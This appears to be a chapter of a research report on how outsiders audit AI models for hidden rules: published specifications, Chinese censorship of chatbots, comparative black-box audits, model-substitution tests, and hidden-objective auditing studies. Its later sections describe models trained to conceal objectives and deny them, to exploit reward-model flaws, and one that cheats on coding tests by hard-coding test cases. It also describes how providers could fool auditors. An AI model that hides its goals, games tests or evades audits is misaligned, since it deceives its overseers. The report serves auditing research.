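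The repetition suggested that the model had memorised a real text, but Willison waited for Anthropic to confirm this before reporting it. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, wrote on 2 December that the text was "based on a real document" and that the company had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning, the stage that uses example answers. She added that the recovered versions were not always completely accurate, though most were "pretty faithful". The document was still changing, and Anthropic intended to publish the full version.

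Anthropic published the document on 21 January 2026 as Claude's constitution. In *Claude's new constitution*, Willison (2026) put its length at over 35,000 tokens, much longer than the text Weiss had recovered. For about two months before then, people had been using a model trained on a document they could not officially read. Weiss's discovery shows that outsiders can sometimes recover written guidance from the weights. But the method works only if the model has memorised the wording, so it would find nothing if the developer had trained the same behaviour through ratings alone.

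### Two public documents and what they omit

OpenAI has published its Model Spec, the counterpart of Anthropic's constitution, since 2024. Both companies have put their documents in the public domain. Anthropic wrote the constitution mainly for Claude, while OpenAI wrote the Spec mainly for people. Much of the constitution explains reasons, because Anthropic wants the model to use judgement in situations that nobody foresaw. The Spec ranks instructions by authority and distinguishes hard rules, which users and developers cannot override, from defaults, which they can. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that clear rules are easier to test, so Anthropic's approach gives up some predictability.

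Neither document is complete. Askell and colleagues write that Anthropic may use some more specific guidelines in training "without broad publication". They expect most to be mundane, such as advice on coding or on ambiguous cybersecurity requests, and promise none should conflict with the constitution. But the cybersecurity advice could decide whether a security student gets an answer. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, and some specialised models don't fully fit it.

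OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) likewise acknowledges that the Spec does not cover "every internal policy distinction". It also gives several reasons why models may depart from the text. Training may lag behind a change in the Spec, which usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead. Training can also accidentally teach something that contradicts the Spec, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also learn to give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently elsewhere.

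Some passages in these documents are promises about the developer's own conduct. OpenAI promises never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT. Anthropic's position on weakened answers is harder to interpret. In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues write that if Claude helps with only part of a task, it should say so and not pass off a deliberately worse answer as its best. Less than five months after publishing this, Anthropic released Fable 5 with a hidden limit designed to produce weaker answers. The company could argue that it had kept to the text, because the constitution covers Claude's conduct and not what Anthropic's other software may do to Claude, but a customer who had read it would still have been misled.

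The developers can also revise the documents as they like. OpenAI keeps the versions of its Spec in a public repository, though it no longer writes a blog post for every update. Anthropic promises to keep an up-to-date version of its constitution on its website. Anthropic also asked outside experts for comments, but a commentary in Lawfare leaves open whether such experts will have any real authority to amend the constitution.

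### How closely do models follow the documents?

*SpecEval* was the first systematic audit of models against their providers' own published specifications. One model wrote test questions for each statement in a specification, the model under test answered them, and a third model judged the answers. Among the 16 models from six developers, Anthropic's followed their developer's specification most closely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's constitution at the time, which was an older and simpler list of principles.

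In March 2026, OpenAI published its own results in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which used 596 short conversations to test 225 clauses of the Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72% of the conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers and could have favoured those like its own, though people had checked the marking guides. Some of the clauses did not exist when OpenAI trained the older models, which put those models at a disadvantage. Guo and Wolfe warn against reading much into the absolute scores, which do not reflect how serious a failure is or how often such a conversation occurs.

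An outside audit, *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, split Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's Spec into 197, then used an AI agent to try to make models break them over several turns of conversation. The violation rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2. In some of the remaining failures, models denied being an AI when an application builder had given them a human persona. The audit could not determine what caused the improvement. The developers may have trained the newer models better on these documents or better in general, or the newer models may have recognised that they were being tested.

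All three tests took their questions from the published text, so none was designed to find a rule that the text leaves out. A model could pass all 205 tests and still avoid criticising one of its developer's investors. Chan makes this point in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* about "secret loyalties", which a developer would be unlikely to list in a public document. Chan also notes that pressure to show good results could lead developers to write vaguer specifications or leave out the behaviours they find hardest to train. When Chan wrote, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published such documents.

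### China's rules for chatbots

Chinese models are the best-studied example of trained political limits, partly because the government publishes the general rule. China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content such as material that incites subversion, promotes separatism or harms the nation's image. Under Article 17, services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before opening to the public. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to the think tank CEIAS. Article 21 provides for penalties under several existing laws.

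The regulator also checks how models answer politically sensitive questions. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes a 2025 campaign during which one developer, BaiChuan, stopped using questionable data sources and others improved the software that blocks sensitive content. The Measures call for both screening and retraining. Companies therefore have reason to put the same limit in both the weights and a filter. They do not usually publish the lists, examples or ratings they use to turn "the nation's image" into something a model can learn, so users cannot tell from the law which questions a given model will refuse.

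### What DeepSeek's reasoning revealed

DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, writes out its reasoning before it answers, which let researchers compare its reasoning with its answers. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) took 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China and asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on each. They also asked it about 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the 2023 Maui wildfires. They sent every question through DeepSeek's own API in February and March 2025.

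Only 12 of the 646 topics, or 1.9%, produced no answer. For another 72, or 11.1%, the reasoning mentioned the topic but the final answer contained none of its keywords. These topics mostly concerned criticism of China's government or leaders, or calls for collective action. Someone who saw only the answer could have taken it for a misunderstanding. None of the 20 comparison topics had either problem.

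That last result is weaker than it looks. If harmless topics had produced off-topic answers at the same 11.1% rate, a sample of 20 would still have had about a one in ten chance of containing none. The comparison questions also left out the words "in China", so they differed from the others in more than sensitivity. But the answers to the comparison questions kept significantly more of the keywords from the reasoning, which supports the main finding.

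Qiu and colleagues then gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, to see what answer it would lead to. Words such as "transparency" and "government" appeared in many of V3's answers but were missing from R1's. This part of the study is harder to interpret because V3 received the reasoning as a new prompt and may sometimes have reviewed the text instead of answering the original question. The most common missing word means "review" or "comment", which fits that explanation.

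### Comparing models from China and elsewhere

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones by asking them 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally 100 times each. The questions drew on events that censors had suppressed, human rights reports and Wikipedia pages blocked in China. The models dated from 2023 and 2025, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

| Model | Developed in | Refusals when asked in Chinese |
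|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60% |
| DeepSeek | China | About 36% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 10% |
| Five Llama and GPT models | United States | 0% to 2.8% |

Some answers were worse than a refusal because they were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who contributed to nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models measured. A user who knew nothing about Liu would have had no reason to suspect a political limit and no way to tell its effect from an ordinary error.

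The gap between the two groups could have causes other than regulation. Chinese developers may train on different data, and decades of censorship have removed much political material from the Chinese internet. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) found that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than in English. A model can therefore acquire a slant without its developer choosing to add one.

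Pan and Xu tested this explanation in two ways. Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models also refused far less often on 30 less sensitive questions, so they were not simply cautious or badly made. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study from before the Measures took effect, had the lowest refusal rate of the four. That fits the idea that the law caused the refusals, but ChatGLM also came from an academic background, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved the cause.

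Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, used a more precise design, testing ten models with requests that differed only in the country named (China, a foreign democracy or an invented place). Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the version about China. General caution could not easily explain this, because the requested activity was the same in every version.

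In another experiment, the researchers varied whether a request could help people organise and whether it supported the government. Chinese models refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests that only expressed an opinion, even when the proposed gathering was peaceful and pro-government. King and colleagues had found much the same pattern among China's human censors in 2013. The models were less selective, however, and also refused some criticism that had little to do with organising. The strictest models were not the hardest to get around. Like the earlier experiment, this one could identify a pattern but could not show who had chosen it.

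### In the weights or on the server?

Only some of these results indicate which layer imposed the limit. Four of the 12 unanswered topics in the DeepSeek audit returned an API error reading "Content Exists Risk", which points to a filter outside the model. The other eight, which returned nothing, and the 72 off-topic answers are ambiguous. Pan and Xu also found that the Ernie Bot service ended the conversation after some questions and erased it from the user's history, which weights alone cannot do.

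DeepSeek has released R1's weights, so researchers can test more directly where a rule is enforced. They can run the model on their own computer, with no DeepSeek filter or prompt, and ask it the same questions they ask the hosted service. If both versions refuse, the limit is probably in the weights. If only the hosted one refuses, the cause is probably a filter, a prompt or a different version of the model. Researchers need to repeat each question many times because answers vary. They also need to use the same settings for both versions, such as temperature, which controls how random the wording is.

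For closed models, only the developer and those it gives access to can run this test. OpenAI reports that it ran its safety tests for GPT-5.6 without system-level safeguards so that the results would reflect the model itself. Users cannot repeat these tests because they use the model with the safeguards in place.

The difference matters most to people outside China. A filter on DeepSeek's servers affects only those who use DeepSeek's service, but a limit in the weights is present in every copy of the model. Liu and colleagues could not separate the two layers, though they also found the China gap among open-weight models. Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and it refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. If that refusal came from the weights, a Brazilian travel company that built its app on a downloaded copy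 could refuse its own customers because of a rule that nobody at the company chose and perhaps nobody there knows about.

### What open weights add

Researchers can repeat a test on a downloaded model months later with exactly the same weights. Others can check the result using the same questions and settings, which matters when the finding is an accusation of censorship. A hosted model may have changed overnight, and its provider can see the researchers' questions and suspend their account. The developer of a downloaded model can't monitor or block the use of a copy on someone else's computer.

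Researchers can also compare models that a developer released before and after a new regulation to see which refusals appeared in between. They can retrain a copy to remove a restriction, so a company that dislikes a limit doesn't have to ask the developer to lift it.

Developers who release a model's weights usually don't release the training data, the ratings or the instructions to raters. Without these, a researcher who finds that a model avoids a topic cannot tell whether the developer penalised answers about it, removed it from the data or never had much data on it. The researcher also cannot tell whether an official asked for the limit. Finding out what people decided takes documents or testimony.

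### The six questions

The table compares a published rule for Claude, such as the ban on giving serious help with a bioweapons attack, with Anthropic's unpublished guidelines and the two kinds of limit in DeepSeek.

| Question | Published hard rule for Claude | Anthropic's unpublished training guidelines | Political limit in DeepSeek's weights | Filter on DeepSeek's hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
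| Is the rule written down anywhere? | Yes | Yes | The law is, but DeepSeek's own version may exist only as data and ratings | Yes, at least in software |
| Has the government or developer published it? | Yes | No, only examples of the subjects covered | Only the general law | Only the general law |
| Does the affected person learn that a limit was applied? | Usually, since Claude should refuse openly | Only if Claude mentions it | When the model refuses, but not when it changes the subject or invents an answer | Sometimes, through an error message |
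| Does that person get a reason? | Often, though Claude need not give one | Not necessarily | Seldom a useful one | Only that the content "exists risk" |
| Is there an appeal? | No, only feedback | No, only feedback | No, but anyone with the skill can retrain a copy | Unclear |
| Can an outsider test the rule? | Yes, against the published text | With difficulty, since there is no text to test against | Yes, repeatedly and on the same copy | Partly, by comparing the service with a downloaded copy |

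## How can outsiders detect a hidden rule by questioning a model?

Most of the strongest models are closed, unlike DeepSeek's R1. Outsiders have only black-box access to these closed models, meaning they can only send inputs and read outputs. One odd answer could be a mistake, so outsiders have to ask many questions.

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2026) compares a suspect model with models from other providers, so nobody has to decide what a neutral answer would be. If a rule is specific to one company, that company's model should differ from the others on the subject of the rule but not on other subjects.

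### The comparative audit, step by step

1. The auditor chooses a target model and a subject on which it may have a hidden limit, such as Chinese politics.
2. The auditor picks baseline models from other providers. They don't have to be unbiased, only unlikely to share the target's rule.
3. The auditor writes questions on the subject and sends the same ones to every model.
4. For each question, the auditor measures how far the target's answer is from the baselines' answers.
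5. A statistical test shows whether the difference is too large and consistent to be chance.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum measured the difference in two ways. One uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two answers is zero when their lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. For a question q, a target T and m baselines, the mean distance is

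d(q) = [dist(T, B₁) + dist(T, B₂) + … + dist(T, Bₘ)] / m.

If the target's answer is 0.05, 0.06 and 0.07 away from three baselines' answers, d(q) is 0.06. The target's score is the average of d(q) over all the questions. This score is hard to interpret on its own, so the auditor calculates the same score for the baselines and uses a t-test to compare them.

The other measure relies on a language model as a judge. It scores each answer on a scale that runs from factual and objective to openly censored or slanted in the provider's favour. The deviation on a question is

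target's score − median of the baselines' scores.

Suppose the judge scores the target 6 and three baselines 2, 2 and 3. The baselines' median is 2, so the deviation is 4. The overall score is the median deviation across all the questions. Arbabi and Kerschbaum used medians because the step from 2 to 3 on such a scale may differ in size from the step from 5 to 6. To test significance, they randomly resampled the questions 20,000 times, allowing repeats, and checked how often the target still scored higher than the baselines.

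### What the audit found

The audit covered eight models from six developers, including two versions each of DeepSeek-R1 and Meta's Llama 4. Each question produced eight answers. The last column of the table gives the gap between the target and the baselines, as scored by two judges on a ten-point scale.

| Subject | Target | Questions | Answers | Mean distance, target | Mean distance, baselines | Judges' gap |
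|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | DeepSeek-R1, hosted by DeepSeek | 100 | 800 | 0.056 | 0.023 | 6 and 7 |
| United States | DeepSeek-R1, hosted by DeepSeek | 100 | 800 | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0 and 0 |
| Meta | Meta AI, Meta's own chatbot | 50 | 400 | 0.052 | 0.027 | 2.75 and 2.5 |

The differences on China and Meta were statistically significant by both measures. The statistics treat the questions as independent, which is doubtful because one model wrote them all in a few categories, but the gaps are large enough that this probably doesn't matter. The American questions, which were also politically sensitive, served as a control. R1 answered them much as the other models did, so it was not simply cautious about politics.

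The versions hosted elsewhere did not stand out. A copy of R1 on Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, answered the questions about China much like the other baselines, as did the open version of Llama 4 on the questions about Meta. An audit of "DeepSeek-R1" that didn't specify the host could therefore have found that the model stood out or that it didn't, depending on which copy was tested.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum also treated each of the eight models in turn as the target. On the American questions, the distance measure wrongly picked out Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta AI, apparently because of their style, while neither judge found anything unusual about them. The distance measure is therefore best for quick first screening, with the judges' scores as confirmation. On some scales the two judges often gave the same answer different scores, but they agreed on which models stood out.

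Finally, the researchers built models with a known slant by training a small Llama model on answers from Claude and from DeepSeek's own R1 service, with R1 supplying 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the mixture. The larger R1's share, the further the model moved from the baselines, and the change was detectable after a single pass through the data. So the method can measure degrees of slant, but even the smallest R1 share was large, and the researchers already knew which subject to ask about.

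### The choice of baselines and questions

A comparative audit cannot detect a rule that every model shares. If all eight models refused to discuss one company's lawsuits, none would stand out. The result also depends on which models the auditor treats as normal. Arbabi and Kerschbaum's baselines were mostly Western, and they acknowledge that Chinese baselines could give a different result. If the baseline models all avoided the Tiananmen massacre, DeepSeek's model would look ordinary, and a model that discussed it freely would be the outlier by the distance measure.

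The auditor may also have a stake in the comparison. In September 2025, the US standards agency, NIST, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American reference models did. In the announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the commerce secretary said that "American AI dominates". The finding agrees with academic work, but the baseline was not neutral, because a government was comparing its own country's models with a rival's.

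Poorly chosen questions can also mislead. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) examined an existing set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive in China. OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of them, because many asked for something harmful involving China. An auditor who counted the refusals of DeepSeek's R1 on that set would have mistaken ordinary safety rules for political censorship.

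A model's answers also depend on the language of the question. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the Chinese model agreed with about 26% of party talking points when asked in Chinese but only 7% in English. The form of the request can matter even more. Naseh and colleagues found that R1 censored direct questions but showed no sign of censorship when they asked it to summarise or translate texts on the same subjects.

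Outsiders can sometimes do without baselines from other providers. Qiu and colleagues compared R1's answers with the reasoning it displayed, so differences between companies could not affect the result. But this works only if the provider shows the reasoning in full.

### Is the limit in DeepSeek's weights?

If DeepSeek trained a political limit into R1's weights, every copy should have it, so the ordinary answers from Amazon's copy are surprising. Other researchers have found strong evidence of limits in the weights. Naseh and colleagues asked the released model 30 questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects, and it censored every answer on 66 of them. In a larger set of 10,030 prompts that R1 censored, it nearly always skipped its reasoning and gave a stock statement favourable to China. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge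 Elicitation*, found that downloaded models from another Chinese family, Qwen3, often made false statements about subjects such as the treatment of Uyghurs.

Both audits of R1 used direct questions about sensitive Chinese subjects, so the questions are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Amazon may have used different settings, added instructions or altered the model. The comparative audit shows that two services offering R1 behaved differently, which does not prove that the weights DeepSeek released are free of the limit.

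The evidence on DeepSeek's smaller models is mixed too. DeepSeek made these by training other companies' open models on R1's output. Naseh and colleagues found that they censored at most 0.3% of the prompts that R1 had censored. Casademunt and colleagues left the 70-billion-parameter version out of their study because it stated far fewer falsehoods than R1. Yet Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* that this version refused requests about Taiwan, protests and human rights. They questioned the model differently, which may explain why their results differ.

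### Is the API serving the stated model?

An auditor who compares two hosts needs to know that both are running the same model. Hosts may compress a model to save money, or retrain it, without telling their customers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for this. The auditor sends 20 to 25 prompts to the API and to a reference copy of the model, and collects about ten answers per prompt from each. The auditor then counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt match, averages the counts, and calculates

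gap = matches within the reference set + matches within the API's set − 2 × matches between the sets.

If two answers match in 20 places on average, whether they come from the same set or different sets, the gap is 20 + 20 − 40 = 0. If answers from the same set still match in 20 places but answers from different sets match in only 15, the gap is 20 + 20 − 30 = 10. To check whether chance could produce such a gap, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the sets many times and recalculate the gap each time.

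In trials with models that the researchers had compressed or otherwise altered, the test typically caught the change 77% of the time. They also audited 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Services from Amazon and Perplexity failed most often. Liang co-founded Together AI, which passed every test, as the paper discloses. These results predate R1, but they show that a model on Amazon's cloud may not behave exactly like the released one.

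Closed models have no public weights to use as a reference. An auditor can still compare an API's current answers with its earlier ones to detect a silent update, or compare a reseller's answers with the official API's. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. One sold access to "GPT-5", but its answers to mathematics and science questions differed from the official model's. A service that passes the test could still differ on questions outside the sample.

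Gao and colleagues retrained a Llama model on computer code and could detect the change even in its continuations of Wikipedia articles. A hidden limit trained permanently into a model's weights may therefore show up on unrelated prompts. But a provider that switches on an add-on only for flagged requests, as Anthropic described for Fable 5, would leave other answers unchanged and could pass this kind of test.

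### Searching for subjects that nobody suspects

A comparative audit can confirm a suspicion about a subject but won't reveal which subjects to suspect. Rager and colleagues tried to find these subjects automatically. They wrote the opening of the model's reply, as if the model were about to list forbidden topics, and let it continue. They then had the model write and answer six requests about each new term. If it refused at least half, they counted the term as restricted and used it to start another list.

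They tested this on Tulu 3, an open model whose developers had published the 36 topics in its safety training data. Within 1,000 prompts, the search found 30 of them by the paper's detailed count (31 in its abstract). Asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 28, so the search added little. But on the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the search found many restrictions on Chinese politics, while simple requests revealed none.

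The search looks for refusals, so it would miss a rule that only makes answers worse. It can only find topics that the model can name. The auditor must also be able to write the start of the model's reply, which the main APIs from OpenAI, Google and xAI did not allow in 2025.

Hidden behaviour more complicated than a refusal is harder to find. *AuditBench* (Conmy, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 models with planted behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation, that the models did not admit to when asked. An automated investigator did best with tools that generated many varied prompts, but its success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that auditors who didn't know whom a model secretly favoured found nothing, and that even those who knew found little.

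### How many questions would it take?

DeepSeek's limit was easy to detect because it affected most questions on a broad subject. Anthropic estimated that the hidden limit in Fable 5 affected 0.03% of traffic. If an auditor sends n independent requests that resemble ordinary traffic, the chance that none of them triggers such a limit is (1 − 0.0003)ⁿ. With 1,000 requests, the auditor has a 26% chance of triggering it at least once. A 95% chance requires about 10,000 requests.

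An auditor who encounters the limit once may also fail to notice it. To recognise weakened answers, the auditor has to measure a drop in quality over many tasks.

Suppose a model normally solves 80% of tasks of a certain kind and the hidden limit reduces this to 70%. The auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real drop, which statisticians call 80% power. The standard formula then gives

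n = 7.85 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

tasks in each group, one with the limit and one without. The factor 7.85 comes from the chosen risk and power. The tasks have to be different, since asking one question 290 times would only show how the model handles that question.

This calculation assumes that every task triggers the limit. If only half do, average accuracy falls to 75%, and the auditor needs about 1,090 tasks per group. If the auditor uses random requests, of which only 0.03% trigger the limit, average accuracy falls by 0.003 percentage points, and the auditor needs about 2.8 billion tasks per group. The test is therefore practical only if the auditor chooses questions likely to trigger the limit.

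It also assumes that the auditor has an unrestricted version of the model, which an outsider usually doesn't. Another provider's model, used as a baseline, might score ten points higher on these tasks for reasons unrelated to a hidden limit. The auditor can allow for this by also testing both models on similar tasks that should not trigger the limit, and checking whether the gap between their scores is wider on the suspected subject. If all the other scores are 80%, this comparison takes about 540 tasks in each of four groups, or nearly 2,200 in total.

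An auditor can ask targeted questions only about a subject they already suspect. Testing many subjects makes false alarms more likely. With 20 subjects and a 5% risk on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Keeping the overall risk near 5% requires about 550 tasks per group instead of 290, or 22,000 tasks over all 20 subjects. The list may also omit the subject that the hidden rule covers, such as pretraining pipelines in the case of Fable 5.

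Auditors can therefore use press reports, leaks and users' complaints to decide what to test. Arbabi and Kerschbaum chose their subjects because journalists had already reported that DeepSeek avoided questions about China and that Meta's chatbot refused some political questions.

### From a pattern to a policy

Even if an audit shows beyond reasonable doubt that a chatbot gives evasive answers about its maker, the company may have no policy on the subject.

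Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained R1 to remove the political censorship and published the result, which had passed Perplexity's own fixed set of test questions. Rager and colleagues found that a compressed version still refused to discuss subjects such as Tiananmen Square, while the uncompressed version answered. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's API had been using the compressed version, and the problem was fixed by 8 April 2025. An outsider who tested only the API could have accused Perplexity of imposing the censorship it had tried to remove.

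A model can also apply a real rule more broadly than its developers intended. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 ordinary training examples. The trained model censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, but it also censored more of its answers about other Chinese subjects that were not in the added examples. An auditor who mapped all of its refusals would have described a much broader rule than the one the researchers had trained it to follow.

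Some evidence narrows down the explanations. Casademunt and colleagues found that the Qwen3 models sometimes answered sensitive questions correctly, so a lack of information alone does not explain their false answers. R1's stock statements about China also suggest deliberate training more strongly than scattered poor answers would, but neither finding shows who chose the limit.

Black-box tests also leave doubt about which layer enforces a rule. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the API for a Qwen model returned server errors on sensitive questions about Taiwan, which suggests that a filter blocked them before they reached the model. Naseh and colleagues found that QwQ, another model from the same company, clearly refused only 13 of their 10,030 prompts when downloaded but was much stricter on the company's website. For closed models, *Six misconceptions about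 large language models* (2026) calls the boundary between weights and filters "empirically opaque". An auditor who could inspect the model's internal activity would have more evidence.

### When the provider recognises the auditor

All these tests assume that the auditor gets the same answers as everyone else. According to a Reuters report recounted in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026), Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to search for scam advertisements. It repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scams it found, so the regulators' searches made the platform look cleaner than it was.

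A provider may need to change only a few answers to pass an audit. Godinot and colleagues consider an audit that checks whether a system approves two groups of people at different rates, with 200 questions for each group. If the gap is one percentage point above the permitted limit, the provider can pass by changing two of the 400 answers. An auditor can plant check questions with known answers, but 20 of them would have less than a 10% chance of exposing a provider that changed only two answers.

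Tests for model substitution have the same weakness. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* warns that a dishonest provider could spot unusual test prompts and send them to the genuine model. *AgentProv* (2026), a newer test based on how models use software tools, distinguished all 66 pairs among 12 models. However, a provider that recognised its questions could still replay recorded responses from the genuine model.

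Auditors can make themselves harder to recognise by using ordinary accounts, spreading their questions over time and mixing them with everyday requests. Godinot and colleagues propose a stronger protection for official audits, in which the provider answers many more questions than the auditor needs and cryptography hides which answers the auditor retrieves. A dishonest provider would have to falsify many more answers to be confident of passing, which would increase its risk of being caught by a check question. But this method requires the provider to take part, which a regulator could demand and a journalist could not.

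## What more can auditors find with access to the inside?

An auditor who can only question a model has to infer a hidden rule from its answers. Inside access may let the auditor read the rule itself, provided the company shows them the right material.

An auditor with black-box access sees only the model's outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the model's internal activity, so the auditor can look for features that activate before a refusal, or retrain a copy to see whether a suppressed ability returns. Access to company records adds the training data, the instructions to raters, the filter settings, the logs of what each filter stopped, and the history of who changed what.

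In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the best-known case for giving auditors access to more than a system's outputs. They argued that black-box tests cannot examine a system's parts separately, can give misleading results and reveal little about why a system fails. They also wanted auditors to see documentation, code and data. Companies worry that such access will leak their secrets, so the paper proposed technical, physical and legal safeguards.

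Fable 5's original hidden limit shows why the kind of access matters. An outsider would have needed hundreds of well-chosen tasks and an unrestricted model for comparison to detect it. An auditor who inspected Fable 5's main weights would probably have found nothing, because the methods Anthropic named did not require changing them. But an auditor with the filter's settings and a log of flagged requests would have seen the limit and how often it applied.

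For a rule that exists only as trained behaviour, the auditor would have to look at the ratings and the weights instead.

### The hidden-objective game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic researchers tested whether auditors could discover a model's hidden objective. The researchers first trained a model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as a supposed preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws, and it went on to exploit others that appeared only in the documents. They also trained it not to reveal that its objective was to exploit these flaws.

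Four teams had three days to investigate, without knowing what the objective was or how the model had acquired it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model through an API and did not find it.

The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to label. Some of these features pointed to reward models and their flaws. The teams also searched the training data, where the invented documents described the flaws outright, and tried prompts designed to get around the model's secrecy.

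This is encouraging, but four teams is a small sample. Even if access had made no difference, there was a one-in-four chance that the single team to fail would be the API team. The successful teams also had both the weights and the data, so the overall result does not show which mattered more.

### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

AuditBench, the collection of models with planted behaviours, allows many more trials because an AI agent does the investigating. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained each one into versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some models learned from 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour, and others from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it and 3,000 ordinary ones.

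The models often confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. One method used only examples of answers that did not confess. The other, called KTO, also penalised confessions. Before this training, models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts and those trained on conversations to about 9%. After KTO, the rates were about 2% and 1%, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. The researchers combined fourteen behaviours with the two ways of instilling them (documents or conversations) and the two ways of hiding them, which produced 56 models.

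The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one more tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. It investigated each model 16 times in each configuration, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
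|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many prompts that the target continues as plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many prompts that make the target write the user's side | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many replies whose opening words the tool supplies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus any one of these techniques without automatic prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat, plus a steering vector meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

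The three best tools were all black-box tools. They take the model out of the assistant role, in which it had learned to keep its secret. For example, some of the models praised the work of Anthropic researchers but treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting, because it had no reason to claim that it worked for Anthropic. When a tool made the model write the user's messages, the model wrote as users who said they were from Anthropic. The agent then posed as such a user, and on the models with the weaker secrecy training it identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts.

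These techniques worked well only when a second model generated the prompts. In two-thirds of the investigations where plain-text continuation was available, the agent on its own never used it.

Although these tools are called "black-box", an auditor needs control over the exact format of the text that the model receives to use them, and many commercial chat services don't allow this. A member of the public therefore has access closer to that of the chat-only agent, which failed nearly two-thirds of the time. A provider could give auditors this control without revealing the model's weights, and AuditBench suggests that it would help them a lot.

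### Why internal evidence often did not help

The white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had the weaker secrecy training. On the models trained with KTO, the tools lowered it by three to four percentage points.

Sheshadri and colleagues call the underlying problem a tool-to-agent gap, because a tool could produce good evidence that the agent then failed to use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder gave a strong clue by identifying features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

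Some tools also misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these. In other cases, an internal tool helped. With chat alone, the agent identified one model's scepticism about AI regulation in one of 16 attempts. It succeeded in eight with the sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. Two of the black-box tools did slightly better, with 15 successes each.

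So internal evidence can be valuable, but the auditor must know how to use it. A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5, or an experienced person, might have used the same clues better.

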